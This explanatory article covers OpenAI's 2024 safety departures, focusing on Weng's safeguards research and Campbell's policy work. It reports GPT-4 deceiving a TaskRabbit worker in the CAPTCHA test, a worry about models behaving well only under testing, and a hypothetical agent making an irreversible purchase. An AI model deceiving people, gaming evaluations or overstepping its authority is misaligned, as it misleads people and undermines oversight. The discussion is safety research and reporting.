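# The departures of Lilian Weng and Rosie Campbell from OpenAI in November 2024

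## OpenAI's safety teams and who left them in 2024

Lilian Weng and Rosie Campbell, who both worked on safety at OpenAI, left in November 2024. Weng was Vice President of Research and Safety. Campbell was a policy researcher, and the company had dissolved her team, AGI Readiness, a month earlier.

Weng and Campbell were far from the first to leave OpenAI in 2024. The company's stated mission is to safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. It had always employed researchers who studied how such a system might go wrong. By the end of 2024 many of the best known of these researchers had left, for quite different reasons.

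### How OpenAI divided the work

At the start of 2024, four teams did most of OpenAI's safety work. In a talk titled *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Aleksander Madry, who then led the Preparedness team, placed the technical teams on a spectrum. Safety Systems was at one end, trying to stop people from using OpenAI's models to do harm. Superalignment was at the other, focused on the danger of AIs themselves harming people, and Preparedness worked on the risks in between. The Decoder instead sorted the teams by how far off the technology was, with Safety Systems covering models already in use and Superalignment covering superhuman AI that might come later.

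Safety Systems, which Weng had built since 2023, was therefore the team closest to the products. It made and tested the safeguards on publicly available models. The division between work on current and future systems was never strict, though. *Software Engineer, AI Safety*, an OpenAI job advertisement for the team, lists the safe deployment of "future AGI" among the team's aims.

The Preparedness team tested new models before release for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required the team to score each model in four areas: cybersecurity; help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. The team was to rate each area low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or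 below, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or below. A model able to do AI research entirely by itself counted as critical, because it might start a runaway cycle of self-improvement. The team sent its findings each month to an advisory group, the company's leadership and the board, but it had no veto. The chief executive, or someone he appointed, made the decision, and the board could reverse it.

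OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could keep control of AI much smarter than themselves, which did not yet exist. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. The company promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by the time of the announcement, to be used over four years.

AGI Readiness advised OpenAI on the company's own capacity to handle increasingly powerful AI and on the world's readiness to manage it, according to NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. The team did not build safeguards. Like Superalignment, it focused mostly on future AI.

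OpenAI closed the two future-facing teams, Superalignment in May 2024 and AGI Readiness in October. Preparedness survived, but in July the company moved the team's leader, Madry, to a job on AI reasoning. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still do core safety work there. Weng left Safety Systems in November.

### The departures from April to September

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, quit OpenAI in April. He wrote in his profile on an online forum that he left because he was "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI." He also refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, risking about $2 million in equity, according to TIME.

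Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, announced his exit in the middle of May. In November 2023 he had voted with the board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in his post within days. Sutskever left without protest, saying he was confident that the company would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". He also said he planned to pursue a personally meaningful project, which turned out to be a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

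Leike resigned the same week and gave a very different account. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that a long disagreement with the leadership over priorities had reached a breaking point. He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Six people familiar with the team's work gave this complaint some support, telling Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. One of them said the company had never settled how to calculate the figure, so nobody knew whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The sources were anonymous, but they agreed with one another. OpenAI folded what remained of Superalignment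 into its wider research, and Leike went to Anthropic, a rival laboratory.

John Schulman, another co-founder, already led work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) for products such as ChatGPT. Futurism reported that he took over the company's lead safety position after Superalignment closed. He held it for about three months before he too left for Anthropic in August, saying that he wanted to return to hands-on technical work and deepen his focus on alignment. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, quotes him as saying, "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI." He called the decision personal. Five months later he left Anthropic as well, which is at least as consistent with a personal decision as with a protest.

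Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, resigned on 25 September. In a statement quoted by O'Brien (2024) in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*, she said she wanted "the time and space to do my own exploration." Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a research vice president, announced their exits the same day, and Altman said that the three had decided independently. By October Murati was in talks to raise more than $100 million for a startup. She was not a safety researcher, and her statement contained no complaint about safety. But Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that she often had to settle arguments between the safety researchers and the commercial side. Meyer also reported that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch.

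### Brundage and the end of AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage, the senior advisor who led AGI Readiness, announced on 23 October that he would leave at the end of that week, after more than six years. The first reason he gave in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* was the limits on publishing. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about everything he thought important. Meyer summarised this as increasingly restrictive limits on what Brundage could say, which is somewhat stronger than the original. Brundage accepted that a company may reasonably impose some constraints, and mentioned that he had helped to write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but he wrote that "the constraints have become too much" for him.

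He also wanted independence, arguing that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working inside it and that people are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He thought fewer people would dismiss his warnings about the speed of AI progress as hype if he made them from outside. He also thought he had done much of what he came to do, having already told the executives and the board where he saw gaps in the company's readiness. He did not know which of these reasons mattered most.

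Brundage's statement that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world is not ready either, drew the most attention. Frontier labs are companies that build the most advanced models, and by readiness he meant the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He did not think OpenAI's leadership would disagree. Whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time was a separate question, he said, and would depend on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems proved to be. He considered recent additions to OpenAI's board a step in the right direction. The statement is therefore less of an accusation than it looks in a headline, although he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career.

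Brundage wrote that companies will not necessarily give safety the attention it deserves, because their interests differ from society's and each expects its rivals to cut corners. He said he was not referring to OpenAI in particular. Altman had given input on a draft of the post, and OpenAI had offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to models for his later work. He had not decided whether to accept, since the help might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. The company said publicly that it fully supported his decision to leave.

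Some readers looked for a harsher, unstated message. One commentator, quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*, reasoned that if Brundage was done advising executives, he must have found that they were not listening. Meyer suggested that Brundage may have tired of seeing his job shrink as OpenAI hired more senior policy staff. Either could be true, but both are guesses. His farewell message to colleagues does show that he worried about employees staying silent. He told them that OpenAI would not make the right decisions if it gave in to groupthink, and that they had an obligation to speak up even when it was hard.

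When Brundage left, OpenAI broke up the team. The economic researchers, who had until recently been a sub-team under Pamela Mishkin, moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The company moved everyone else to other teams. Brundage was handing some projects to Josh Achiam, who was setting up a team called Mission Alignment.

Richard Ngo, a governance researcher who reported to Brundage, resigned in November, the week after Weng. In a message quoted in Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he wrote that unanswered questions about the past year had made it harder for him to believe his work at OpenAI "would benefit the world long-term". He also said he had really enjoyed his time there and that these concerns were not his only reason for leaving.

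Steven Adler, who had led safety work on product launches and on long-term AI systems, left in late 2024 but didn't announce it until January 2025. According to *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025), he called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" and wrote that no lab had solved alignment. He argued that even a lab that wanted to be responsible would have to speed up if others cut corners.

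Of these eight people, only Kokotajlo, Leike and Ngo criticised OpenAI itself, and Ngo's criticism was mild. Brundage and Adler criticised the conditions under which every lab works. Murati criticised nobody, and Sutskever and Schulman made a point of expressing confidence in the company. Leike's and Schulman's accounts are hard to reconcile, since they led alignment work within months of each other but disagreed about how well OpenAI supported it. Fortune's sources support Leike's account of the period before May, though Schulman may have been referring to the months after.

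### How many safety staff left

The most widely repeated figure for the departures comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained in August 2024. This is one former employee's estimate, made four months after he left. It covers people who worked on the long-term risks of AGI but excludes staff who made current products safe, which was the main work of Safety Systems. Kokotajlo thought the people who left were "sort of individually giving up", but he said he could not speak to the reasoning behind every resignation. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. Brundage made a milder version of this complaint in October.

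OpenAI did not initially respond to Goldman. A day after publication, she added a statement in which the company said it was proud of its safety record and its "scientific approach to addressing risk", and welcomed rigorous debate. It gave no headcount of its own. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee in May, and announced in September that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board.

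Meanwhile, OpenAI grew from roughly 770 employees in November 2023 to more than 1,700 by September 2024. By then, 80% of the staff had joined since the release of ChatGPT, according to The Star's *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024). If Kokotajlo's numbers are about right, AGI safety researchers fell from around 4% of the company to under 1%.

General turnover does not explain the losses. According to an analysis reported by Sherwood News, only 41 of the 702 employees (about 6%) who signed a letter to the board during the crisis over Altman's firing had left by September 2024. At that rate, a group of 30 would have lost two people, but Kokotajlo counted about 14 departures. The analysis relied on public data and probably missed some exits, but not enough to explain the difference. The importance of the losses is also disputed. Goldman notes that prominent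 researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun considered the danger from AGI overhyped, but that AGI safety researchers had produced some of the best methods for controlling today's models.

### What departing staff were free to say

For years, a polite farewell from a departing OpenAI employee was weak evidence that they had no complaints. In May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the contract that OpenAI gave to departing employees. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, she wrote in a passage quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, and even acknowledging the agreement violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which for many were worth millions of dollars. The practice went back to at least 2019.

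Altman apologised in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Vox then obtained company documents that, Gizmodo reported, Altman and other executives had signed under similar terms, though his signature does not prove that he had read the clause. Todor Markov, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, later stated in a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025) that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, and he made the declaration in support of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

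The company withdrew the terms on 23 May. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it removed them from its exit paperwork, promised not to cancel vested equity, and released former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning unless OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. The exception left some people bound, and outsiders could not tell which. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from soon afterwards, noted that few former employees had publicly confirmed their release.

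Sutskever wrote his farewell while the old terms were still in force, so his praise deserves some caution, although he may have meant every word. Schulman, Murati, Brundage, Ngo, Weng and Campbell all left after the change, so the old standard clause cannot explain anything they left out. They still had ordinary duties of confidentiality, and often friends at the company. Obsolete suggests that safety researchers may also hold back because denouncing OpenAI could deter other careful people from joining, which the researchers would not want if people inside can still change how the company behaves. Brundage's post is at least consistent with this, since he advised most people who had the chance to work at OpenAI to take it.

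## Lilian Weng's work at OpenAI and her resignation

Weng worked on robotics before she worked on safety. In an interview OpenAI published as *The power of continuous learning* (2022), she said she had spent her first two and a half years at the company on its robotics team, which wanted to teach a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for the ones that work. It trained the program entirely in simulation, changing the simulated world at random so that the program could also control a real hand, and the hand solved the cube.

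At the start of 2021, Weng began leading Applied AI Research, a team that prepared language models for practical use. According to *Lilian Weng's Main Security Researcher Resigns From OpenAI*, an account of her farewell note by the Indonesian outlet VOI, the team launched the first versions of three services for outside developers. Fine-tuning let customers train a model further on their own examples. Embeddings turned text into lists of numbers, which a program could compare to find passages with similar meanings. The moderation endpoint checked text for harmful content.

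This product work led her to safety. When OpenAI asked in December 2022 which projects made her proudest, she named the robot hand and then several language model safety projects, including the classifier behind the moderation endpoint. She had also worked on DALL·E, the company's image generator, which drew only women when users asked for a nurse and only white people when they asked for a professor. She believed OpenAI was on the right track towards AGI, but she said, "The most urgent challenges right now are alignment and safety." Part of her argument was that people would get less value from a powerful system if they could not make it pursue their goals.

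### The moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) explained how OpenAI built the classifier. Weng was one of three authors who contributed equally. Another was Todor Markov, who later accused Altman of lying to employees. Steven Adler was also a co-author.

The classifier covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It gave separate scores for the worst forms of the first three, such as hateful text that threatens violence. Its definitions excluded material such as sex education and hate speech that a writer quotes to comment on it.

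Harmful text was so rare that the team struggled to find enough of it to learn from. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Public datasets did not solve the problem, because their texts were usually much shorter than what OpenAI's customers sent, and the team could hardly find any on self-harm or graphic violence. The team had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, write the first examples.

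After that, the team relied on active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the examples that people label next. The team masked personal information in a large random sample of customer traffic and ran the latest classifier on it. They then selected some texts at random, so that the training data still resembled ordinary traffic. They selected others because they had high scores and were probably harmful, or because they scored near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. After adjusting the mix for variety, the team had people label the texts, retrained the classifier on them and repeated the process.

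To measure how much this helped, Markov and colleagues trained one classifier with active learning and another with random selection. Both began with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the researchers scored 500,000 texts from customer traffic and chose about 2,000 to label. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were harmful in some way, against 3.4% of the random ones. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the texts chosen by active learning and 0.03% of the random ones, a 22-fold difference, and the difference was at least tenfold in every category. The classifier trained with active learning also improved more in every category.

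An early version of the classifier learned the wrong patterns from harmful text and labelled the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The researchers responded by adding 69,000 artificial examples. Many applied the same insult either to a group of people, which counted as hateful, or to an object such as a black blanket, which did not. The classifier's score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some bias remained, and the researchers reported that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score.

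The team compared the finished classifier with Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. OpenAI's classifier did better in every comparable category on test data labelled with OpenAI's definitions, while Perspective did better in four of five categories on Jigsaw's data. OpenAI's classifier also did somewhat better on two outside collections of hate speech, which were a fairer test because OpenAI had not trained on them. Only about 5% of its training examples were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested it in those languages.

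### Safety Systems and the vice presidency

After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, Weng took charge of combining OpenAI's work on deployed models into Safety Systems. Huxiu's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, describes a remit that included model behaviour, content moderation, safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In May 2024 she became an original member of the Safety and Security Committee, alongside Altman, Madry and Schulman, and in August she became Vice President of Research and Safety.

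Some accounts say she also took over Preparedness after OpenAI moved Madry in July, while others name Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. The evidence for Candela is better. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, which draws on reporting by The Information, states that he took over in July and that Tejal Patwardhan managed the team day to day. Candela's LinkedIn profile later described him as "Former Head of Preparedness at OpenAI." Weng may have overseen his team as vice president, which would explain why some accounts name her.

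### Turning a written rule into a reward

Safety Systems also had to decide how a chatbot should respond to a harmful request, which is harder than detecting one. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to train this behaviour. Weng was the last of its ten authors, who also included Schulman, Achiam and Johannes Heidecke. Heidecke succeeded her as head of Safety Systems, according to The Next Web.

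The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rated a chatbot's responses, and developers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then trained the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model rated highly. The results depended heavily on the raters' instructions. In one OpenAI experiment, when users' messages were about self-harm, some raters favoured responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Each time OpenAI changed its policy, it might have to pay for new ratings.

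Mu and colleagues instead wrote the policy as detailed rules and had a language model check them. Suppose a user asks for a malware program. The researchers wanted the chatbot to refuse with a brief apology and no lecture. They broke this rule into propositions that are either true or false of a response:

- It contains a short apology.
- It states clearly that the chatbot cannot comply.
- It criticises the user or the request.
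- It provides at least part of what the user asked for.

In an ideal refusal, the first two are true and the last two are false. A refusal that calls the request reprehensible ranks lower, and a response that contains the malware ranks last.

A language model called the grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The method also combines these estimates into the probability that the response belongs to a broader class, such as "ideal" or "disallowed". It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

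total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a probability and each w is its weight. The rules were needed because the helpfulness score alone did not separate good refusals from responses containing forbidden material.

To set the weights, the researchers generated responses of known quality to thousands of prompts. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, they might produce one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the forbidden content. A program then adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, each better response scored at least a point higher than each worse one. The adjustment took a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop.

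The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand. In one version, an ideal response earned 1 point and disallowed content lost 1. Suppose the malware scores 1.5 points higher than a polite refusal on helpfulness, and the grader is certain about both responses. The rules give the refusal a two-point advantage, so it scores half a point higher overall and training pushes the chatbot towards refusing. But hand-set weights generally made the chatbot refuse too many harmless requests, so the researchers preferred the fitted ones.

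People labelled only 518 responses for the whole process, and the researchers used these to refine the grader's instructions. The grader had to be a large model. The largest one they tried judged the propositions correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 44% for the smallest.

In the main test, researchers on the team judged responses without knowing which of three chatbots had written them. The F1 score in the table combines the two percentages beside it and is low if either of them is.

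| How OpenAI trained the chatbot | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The paper emphasised that its method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for human feedback. But the chatbot trained on human safety ratings was the safest of the three, and it scored badly only because it refused about 15% of harmless requests. A chatbot trained without safety data scored higher, which suggests that these test prompts were fairly easy to handle safely. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, only 69% of responses from the chatbot without safety data were free of disallowed content, compared with 96% for rule-based rewards and nearly 100% for human ratings. The rules made the chatbot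 much safer without making it overcautious, though human ratings made it slightly safer.

The comparison also depended on how well OpenAI had collected the human ratings. The team's first chatbot trained on them refused every harmless request in the evaluation, because the data contained too few examples of refusals rated as bad answers. The team added more by hand and used the corrected version as its baseline. Better ratings might have narrowed the gap further. Mu and colleagues also warned that replacing human judgement with a language model's could magnify the model's biases, and that rules would be harder to write for subjective tasks such as judging an essay.

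Both papers were about safeguards for models that OpenAI was already selling or about to release. Markov and colleagues suggested that similar classifiers might eventually help make very capable AI reliable, but controlling AI smarter than people was Superalignment's job. Weng's resignation was therefore a different kind of loss from Sutskever's or Leike's.

### The farewell note

Weng announced on 8 November 2024 that her last day at OpenAI would be 15 November. According to VOI, she wrote in her note that she had learned a lot and was ready to start something new. She looked back on her work there, from the robot hand to the moderation tools and the training of models to handle sensitive requests. She wrote that she was proud of everyone in Safety Systems and confident that the team would keep doing well.

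Safety Systems had grown from nothing to more than 80 people. According to Huxiu, Weng highlighted this growth and the team's work on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the voice features and o1, which OpenAI had released that September. The expansion makes it hard to apply Leike's complaint about resources to her part of the company. OpenAI was clearly willing to hire people to make its products safer, even as its AGI safety researchers were leaving. But a team of that size could still have lacked time or authority.

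Weng wrote that she had worked at OpenAI for "almost 7 years". Her 2022 interview implies a slightly shorter stay. If she spent two and a half years in robotics and moved directly to the applied team at the start of 2021, she joined in mid-2018 and left after just under six and a half years. "Almost 7 years" would fit better if she joined in early 2018 and had a gap of some months between the robotics and applied jobs. Huxiu says only that she joined around 2018.

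In her note, Weng gave a personal reason for leaving. She did not attribute her decision to a dispute over safety, a disagreement with management or commercial pressure. Unlike Schulman in August, she also did not rule out a lack of support as a reason. Apart from praising her own team, she said little about her opinion of OpenAI's safety practices.

### Was it a safety resignation?

The press quickly connected her exit to other departures. Mugendi (2024) published *Lilian Weng Exits OpenAI Adding To a List of Safety Team Departures* the day after the announcement, and Obsolete later included her in an "exodus of leadership and safety staff". That phrase accurately described who had left. Weng was one of OpenAI's most senior safety officials, and she resigned about two weeks after Brundage announced his departure and the company broke up his team.

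Some coverage also implied that the people on the list shared a motive. An English summary of DataFunTalk's *OpenAI VP Lilian Weng Departs and Shares Full AI Safety Talk Transcript* groups Weng with Brundage, Sutskever and Leike, and attributes to all three men the worry that products had overtaken safety culture, though only Leike had said so. The article also covers Weng's recent talk at an event held by Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, where she told a general audience that AI safety was everyone's responsibility, not just researchers'. She evidently still cared about AI safety, but that doesn't establish what she thought of OpenAI.

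Huxiu argues that the public record does not support the idea that she left because she was disappointed with OpenAI or clashed with it over safety. The article appeared in July 2026, when she was returning to the company. Her return fits this interpretation but is weak evidence about her state of mind twenty months earlier, since both she and OpenAI could have changed in the meantime.

Her silence doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI had dropped its standard non-disparagement clause by then, but a senior executive has ordinary reasons not to criticize her employer in a note praising her team of more than 80 people, whatever she thinks. She said she wanted to do something new after more than six years, which is believable, and nothing on the public record contradicts it. She may also have had concerns that she kept to herself.

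## Rosie Campbell's policy work and her farewell post

Campbell studied physics and computer science and then joined the BBC's research department, she said in *Inside OpenAI's trust and safety operation*, a March 2024 episode of the podcast Knowledge Distillation. Around that time she read *Doing Good Better*, a book about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their resources. Through it she learned that a small number of people were worried about the risks of AI, and she decided to join them. In 2018 she moved to the United States to become assistant director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at UC Berkeley. She then worked at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, on how researchers should publish increasingly advanced AI work, according to the Foresight Institute's *2022 Fellow Rosie Campbell*.

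Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021, when it had around 200 employees. She first worked on the safety of the API, the service that lets outside developers build OpenAI's models into their own products. She designed policies for its users and worked on the systems for monitoring them and responding to incidents. Weng's team built its moderation classifier for the same service. Campbell told the podcast she had so many different tasks that she "constantly felt underwater". By 2022 she was leading a team of safety specialists.

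Around early 2023, Campbell moved to Policy Research, which Brundage led. She later led its Policy Frontiers team, which looked for policy problems that were a few years away and that few people were studying. Her profile at the Roots of Progress Institute gives three examples: the governance of AI agents, the ethics of digital minds, and how AI affects what people know and believe.

Campbell probably belonged to AGI Readiness for well under a year before OpenAI dissolved it. She spent her first year and a half at the company on the API. In the March 2024 interview she listed OpenAI's safety teams, put herself in Policy Research, which Brundage led before he led AGI Readiness, and did not mention AGI Readiness. She was on the AGI Readiness team later that year. Some later press accounts wrongly say she joined it in 2021.

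### Dangerous capabilities and digital minds

In her farewell, Campbell named three subjects she had worked on: dangerous capability evaluations, digital sentience and the governance of agentic systems.

Dangerous capability evaluations, like those of the Preparedness team, test models for skills such as hacking. Campbell told Knowledge Distillation that they range from sets of questions with known answers, which are cheap to run and easy to score, to elaborate trials in which the model tries to carry out a task. She gave the example of a trial in which METR, then named ARC Evals, examined whether GPT-4 could take steps towards copying itself onto the internet. In her account, the model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a visual impairment.

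It would be hard to learn the same thing from a questionnaire. Campbell said she did not know how she would write one for self-copying, and suggested it might have to ask about something indirect, such as cryptocurrency. But the elaborate trials are expensive and can involve real people who do not know they are part of a test. Her team discussed running cheap automated tests often and using a high score to trigger the expensive ones. This saves money but works only if the cheap tests rarely miss a dangerous model.

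For many problems, she thought a company could release a model in a limited way, watch how people used it and patch the faults. But it would have to rule out some abilities before release, such as spreading across the internet without help or helping somebody design a highly infectious and deadly pathogen. She also worried that a model might behave well during safety tests to get itself deployed. She said better tools for inspecting the inside of a model could help with that, and could also show why a present-day system had unfairly refused someone credit.

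Campbell's work on digital sentience was at a much earlier stage. She was studying whether an AI system could have experiences, or some other quality that would make its treatment matter morally, and how anyone could tell. She was unsure whether existing techniques could produce such a system, but she worried that companies might make huge numbers of copies before anyone had settled the question. She compared this with factory farming, which continues although many people believe that animals can suffer.

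Some of the policy questions arise even if no AI is ever conscious. People were already becoming attached to AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and Campbell asked whether those people should have any rights when a company decides to shut their AI partner down. She also wondered whether an AI system that makes transactions might need a limited legal status, as corporations have, even if nobody believes it is a person. She admitted that her team did not yet have much concrete or useful to say on the subject. She later became managing director of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the moral status of AI, according to the Foresight Institute.

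### A plan for governing AI agents

The clearest published example of this policy work is *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), which OpenAI released in December 2023. Brundage was one of its three lead authors. OpenAI's page for the paper lists Campbell among 13 contributing authors, along with Adler and Mishkin, but does not specify which parts she wrote.

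An agent here is an AI system that takes actions to reach a goal instead of only answering questions. Shavit and colleagues treated this as a matter of degree, counting a system as more agentic if it can pursue harder goals, work in more complicated surroundings, adapt to surprises and manage with less supervision. Campbell explained on the podcast how a program that only produces text could affect the world, for example by sending a request to an airline's booking system, which would then issue a ticket.

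The paper divides duties among three parties. The model developer trains the underlying model. The system deployer builds the product around it and connects it to tools such as email or payments. The user gives the system a goal. A company can have two of these roles or share one with another company. If a firm builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's technology, OpenAI is the developer, both companies are deployers, and the customer arranging a meeting is the user.

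Shavit and colleagues imagined a user, living outside Japan, who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. They pointed out that the developer, the deployer, the user and even the airline could each have prevented this, so each can blame the others. Their answer was for society to agree on what each party should normally do, which would make it easier to see who had failed to do it. They proposed seven practices as a start. Applied to the cheesecake, these would work roughly as follows:

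1. The deployer or the user checks beforehand that the agent is reliable enough for this kind of shopping. Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would complete fifty steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time.
2. The deployer makes the agent ask for approval before a large or irreversible purchase, and the user refuses the ticket. This fails if the agent asks so often that the user approves everything without reading it.
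3. The developer gives the model sensible defaults, such as assuming that people would rather not spend money, and trains it to ask when it is unsure what they want.
4. The deployer shows the user the agent's reasoning and a record of its actions. The user may then spot the flight in time, although models do not always rely on the reasoning they write out.
5. The deployer or the user sets up a second AI system to check the agent's actions against the user's goal. This could catch the ticket when nobody is watching. It also adds to the cost, and a malicious instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the monitor as well.
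6. The airline asks for an identifier that connects the agent to an accountable person. This would do more to deter fraud than to prevent an honest mistake.
7. The deployer makes sure that the user can stop the agent at any moment and cut off its access to their money. That might not recover the fare, but it would prevent the agent from going on to book a hotel.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause problems. If it has invited two of five people to a meeting when the user shuts it down, those two may turn up for nothing. Shavit and colleagues suggested that an agent should prepare for this, for example with a script that would warn the two invitees.

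The paper contains proposals and open questions, but no experiments measuring how much harm the practices would prevent. Shavit and colleagues wrote that the seven practices together were insufficient for the risks of existing AI, "let alone mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced AI." They did not cover how to protect agents from hackers, and they made no strong recommendation on how to divide responsibility, beyond the principle that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

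Some dangers would remain even if every party behaved sensibly on its own. A software company might let agents write code without human review because it believes a competitor is doing so, and then every company's code becomes easier to attack. Campbell worried most about agents in critical infrastructure, such as energy or financial systems, where they might work well nearly all the time but fail badly in unusual cases. She hoped the AI industry could copy the airlines, which had accepted common standards. Any one airline could save money by neglecting safety, but a crash frightens passengers away from all of them.

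### The post of 30 November 2024

Campbell announced her exit in her Substack newsletter at the end of her last week at OpenAI. Most of the post was a message she had sent to colleagues on Slack, which helps explain its affectionate tone.

She wrote that she had always wanted to help make AGI safe and beneficial, and that she was leaving because "after Miles's departure and the dissolution of the AGI Readiness team" she believed she could do this more effectively from outside. She was glad that OpenAI had supported a "neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research", and it broke her heart a little that she could see no place there to continue it. OpenAI gave the team's members the chance to find other jobs in the company, as Piedmont Exedra reported from her 2026 court testimony, but she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do.

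Her thanks deserve as much weight as her disappointment. Few companies would have paid someone to think about the rights of AI companions, and OpenAI did so while it was growing very fast. The company also still worked on some of her subjects. Its Preparedness team, for example, tested for dangerous capabilities. But no team was as obviously responsible for digital sentience, or for the broader job of looking for problems that nobody else was working on yet.

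Campbell also wrote that she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last ~year" and by the loss of many people who had shaped the culture. She didn't identify the shifts, but Futurism noted that the period went back to the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which is a reasonable guess about part of what she meant. That period also included the end of Superalignment and most of the well-known safety departures. She had sounded more cheerful about the changes at OpenAI in March 2024, when she told the podcast that she missed the intimacy of a startup but that it was a relief to have established processes and colleagues with deep expertise.

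Campbell left her colleagues four pieces of advice, acknowledging that she risked being presumptuous. People seldom offer such reminders unless they think somebody needs them, so each one is a clue to what worried her, though not an accusation.

The first was to remember that the mission is not just to "build AGI", because so much remained to be done to make sure it benefits humanity. This suggests she thought some people at OpenAI had begun to treat building the technology as the whole job. OpenAI had just closed her team, which had worked on making AGI beneficial.

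She then asked colleagues to consider seriously that their "current approach to safety might not be sufficient" for vastly more powerful systems, which they thought could arrive within the decade. This is the closest she came to criticising OpenAI's safety work, but she was writing about future systems and did not say whether the safeguards on existing models were good enough. The concern was hardly new at OpenAI. A year earlier, the company had published a paper with Campbell's name on it that was blunter about the limits of its proposals for agents. Her advice implies that she doubted whether colleagues were acting on a problem that many of them would have acknowledged.

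Third, she asked them to try to say true things even when these were inconvenient or hard to face. Brundage had given similar advice a month before, when he warned against groupthink. Both evidently thought staff might find it difficult to speak up. Campbell did not accuse anyone of lying or any manager of silencing anyone, and the advice would suit almost any organisation with a great deal of money at stake.

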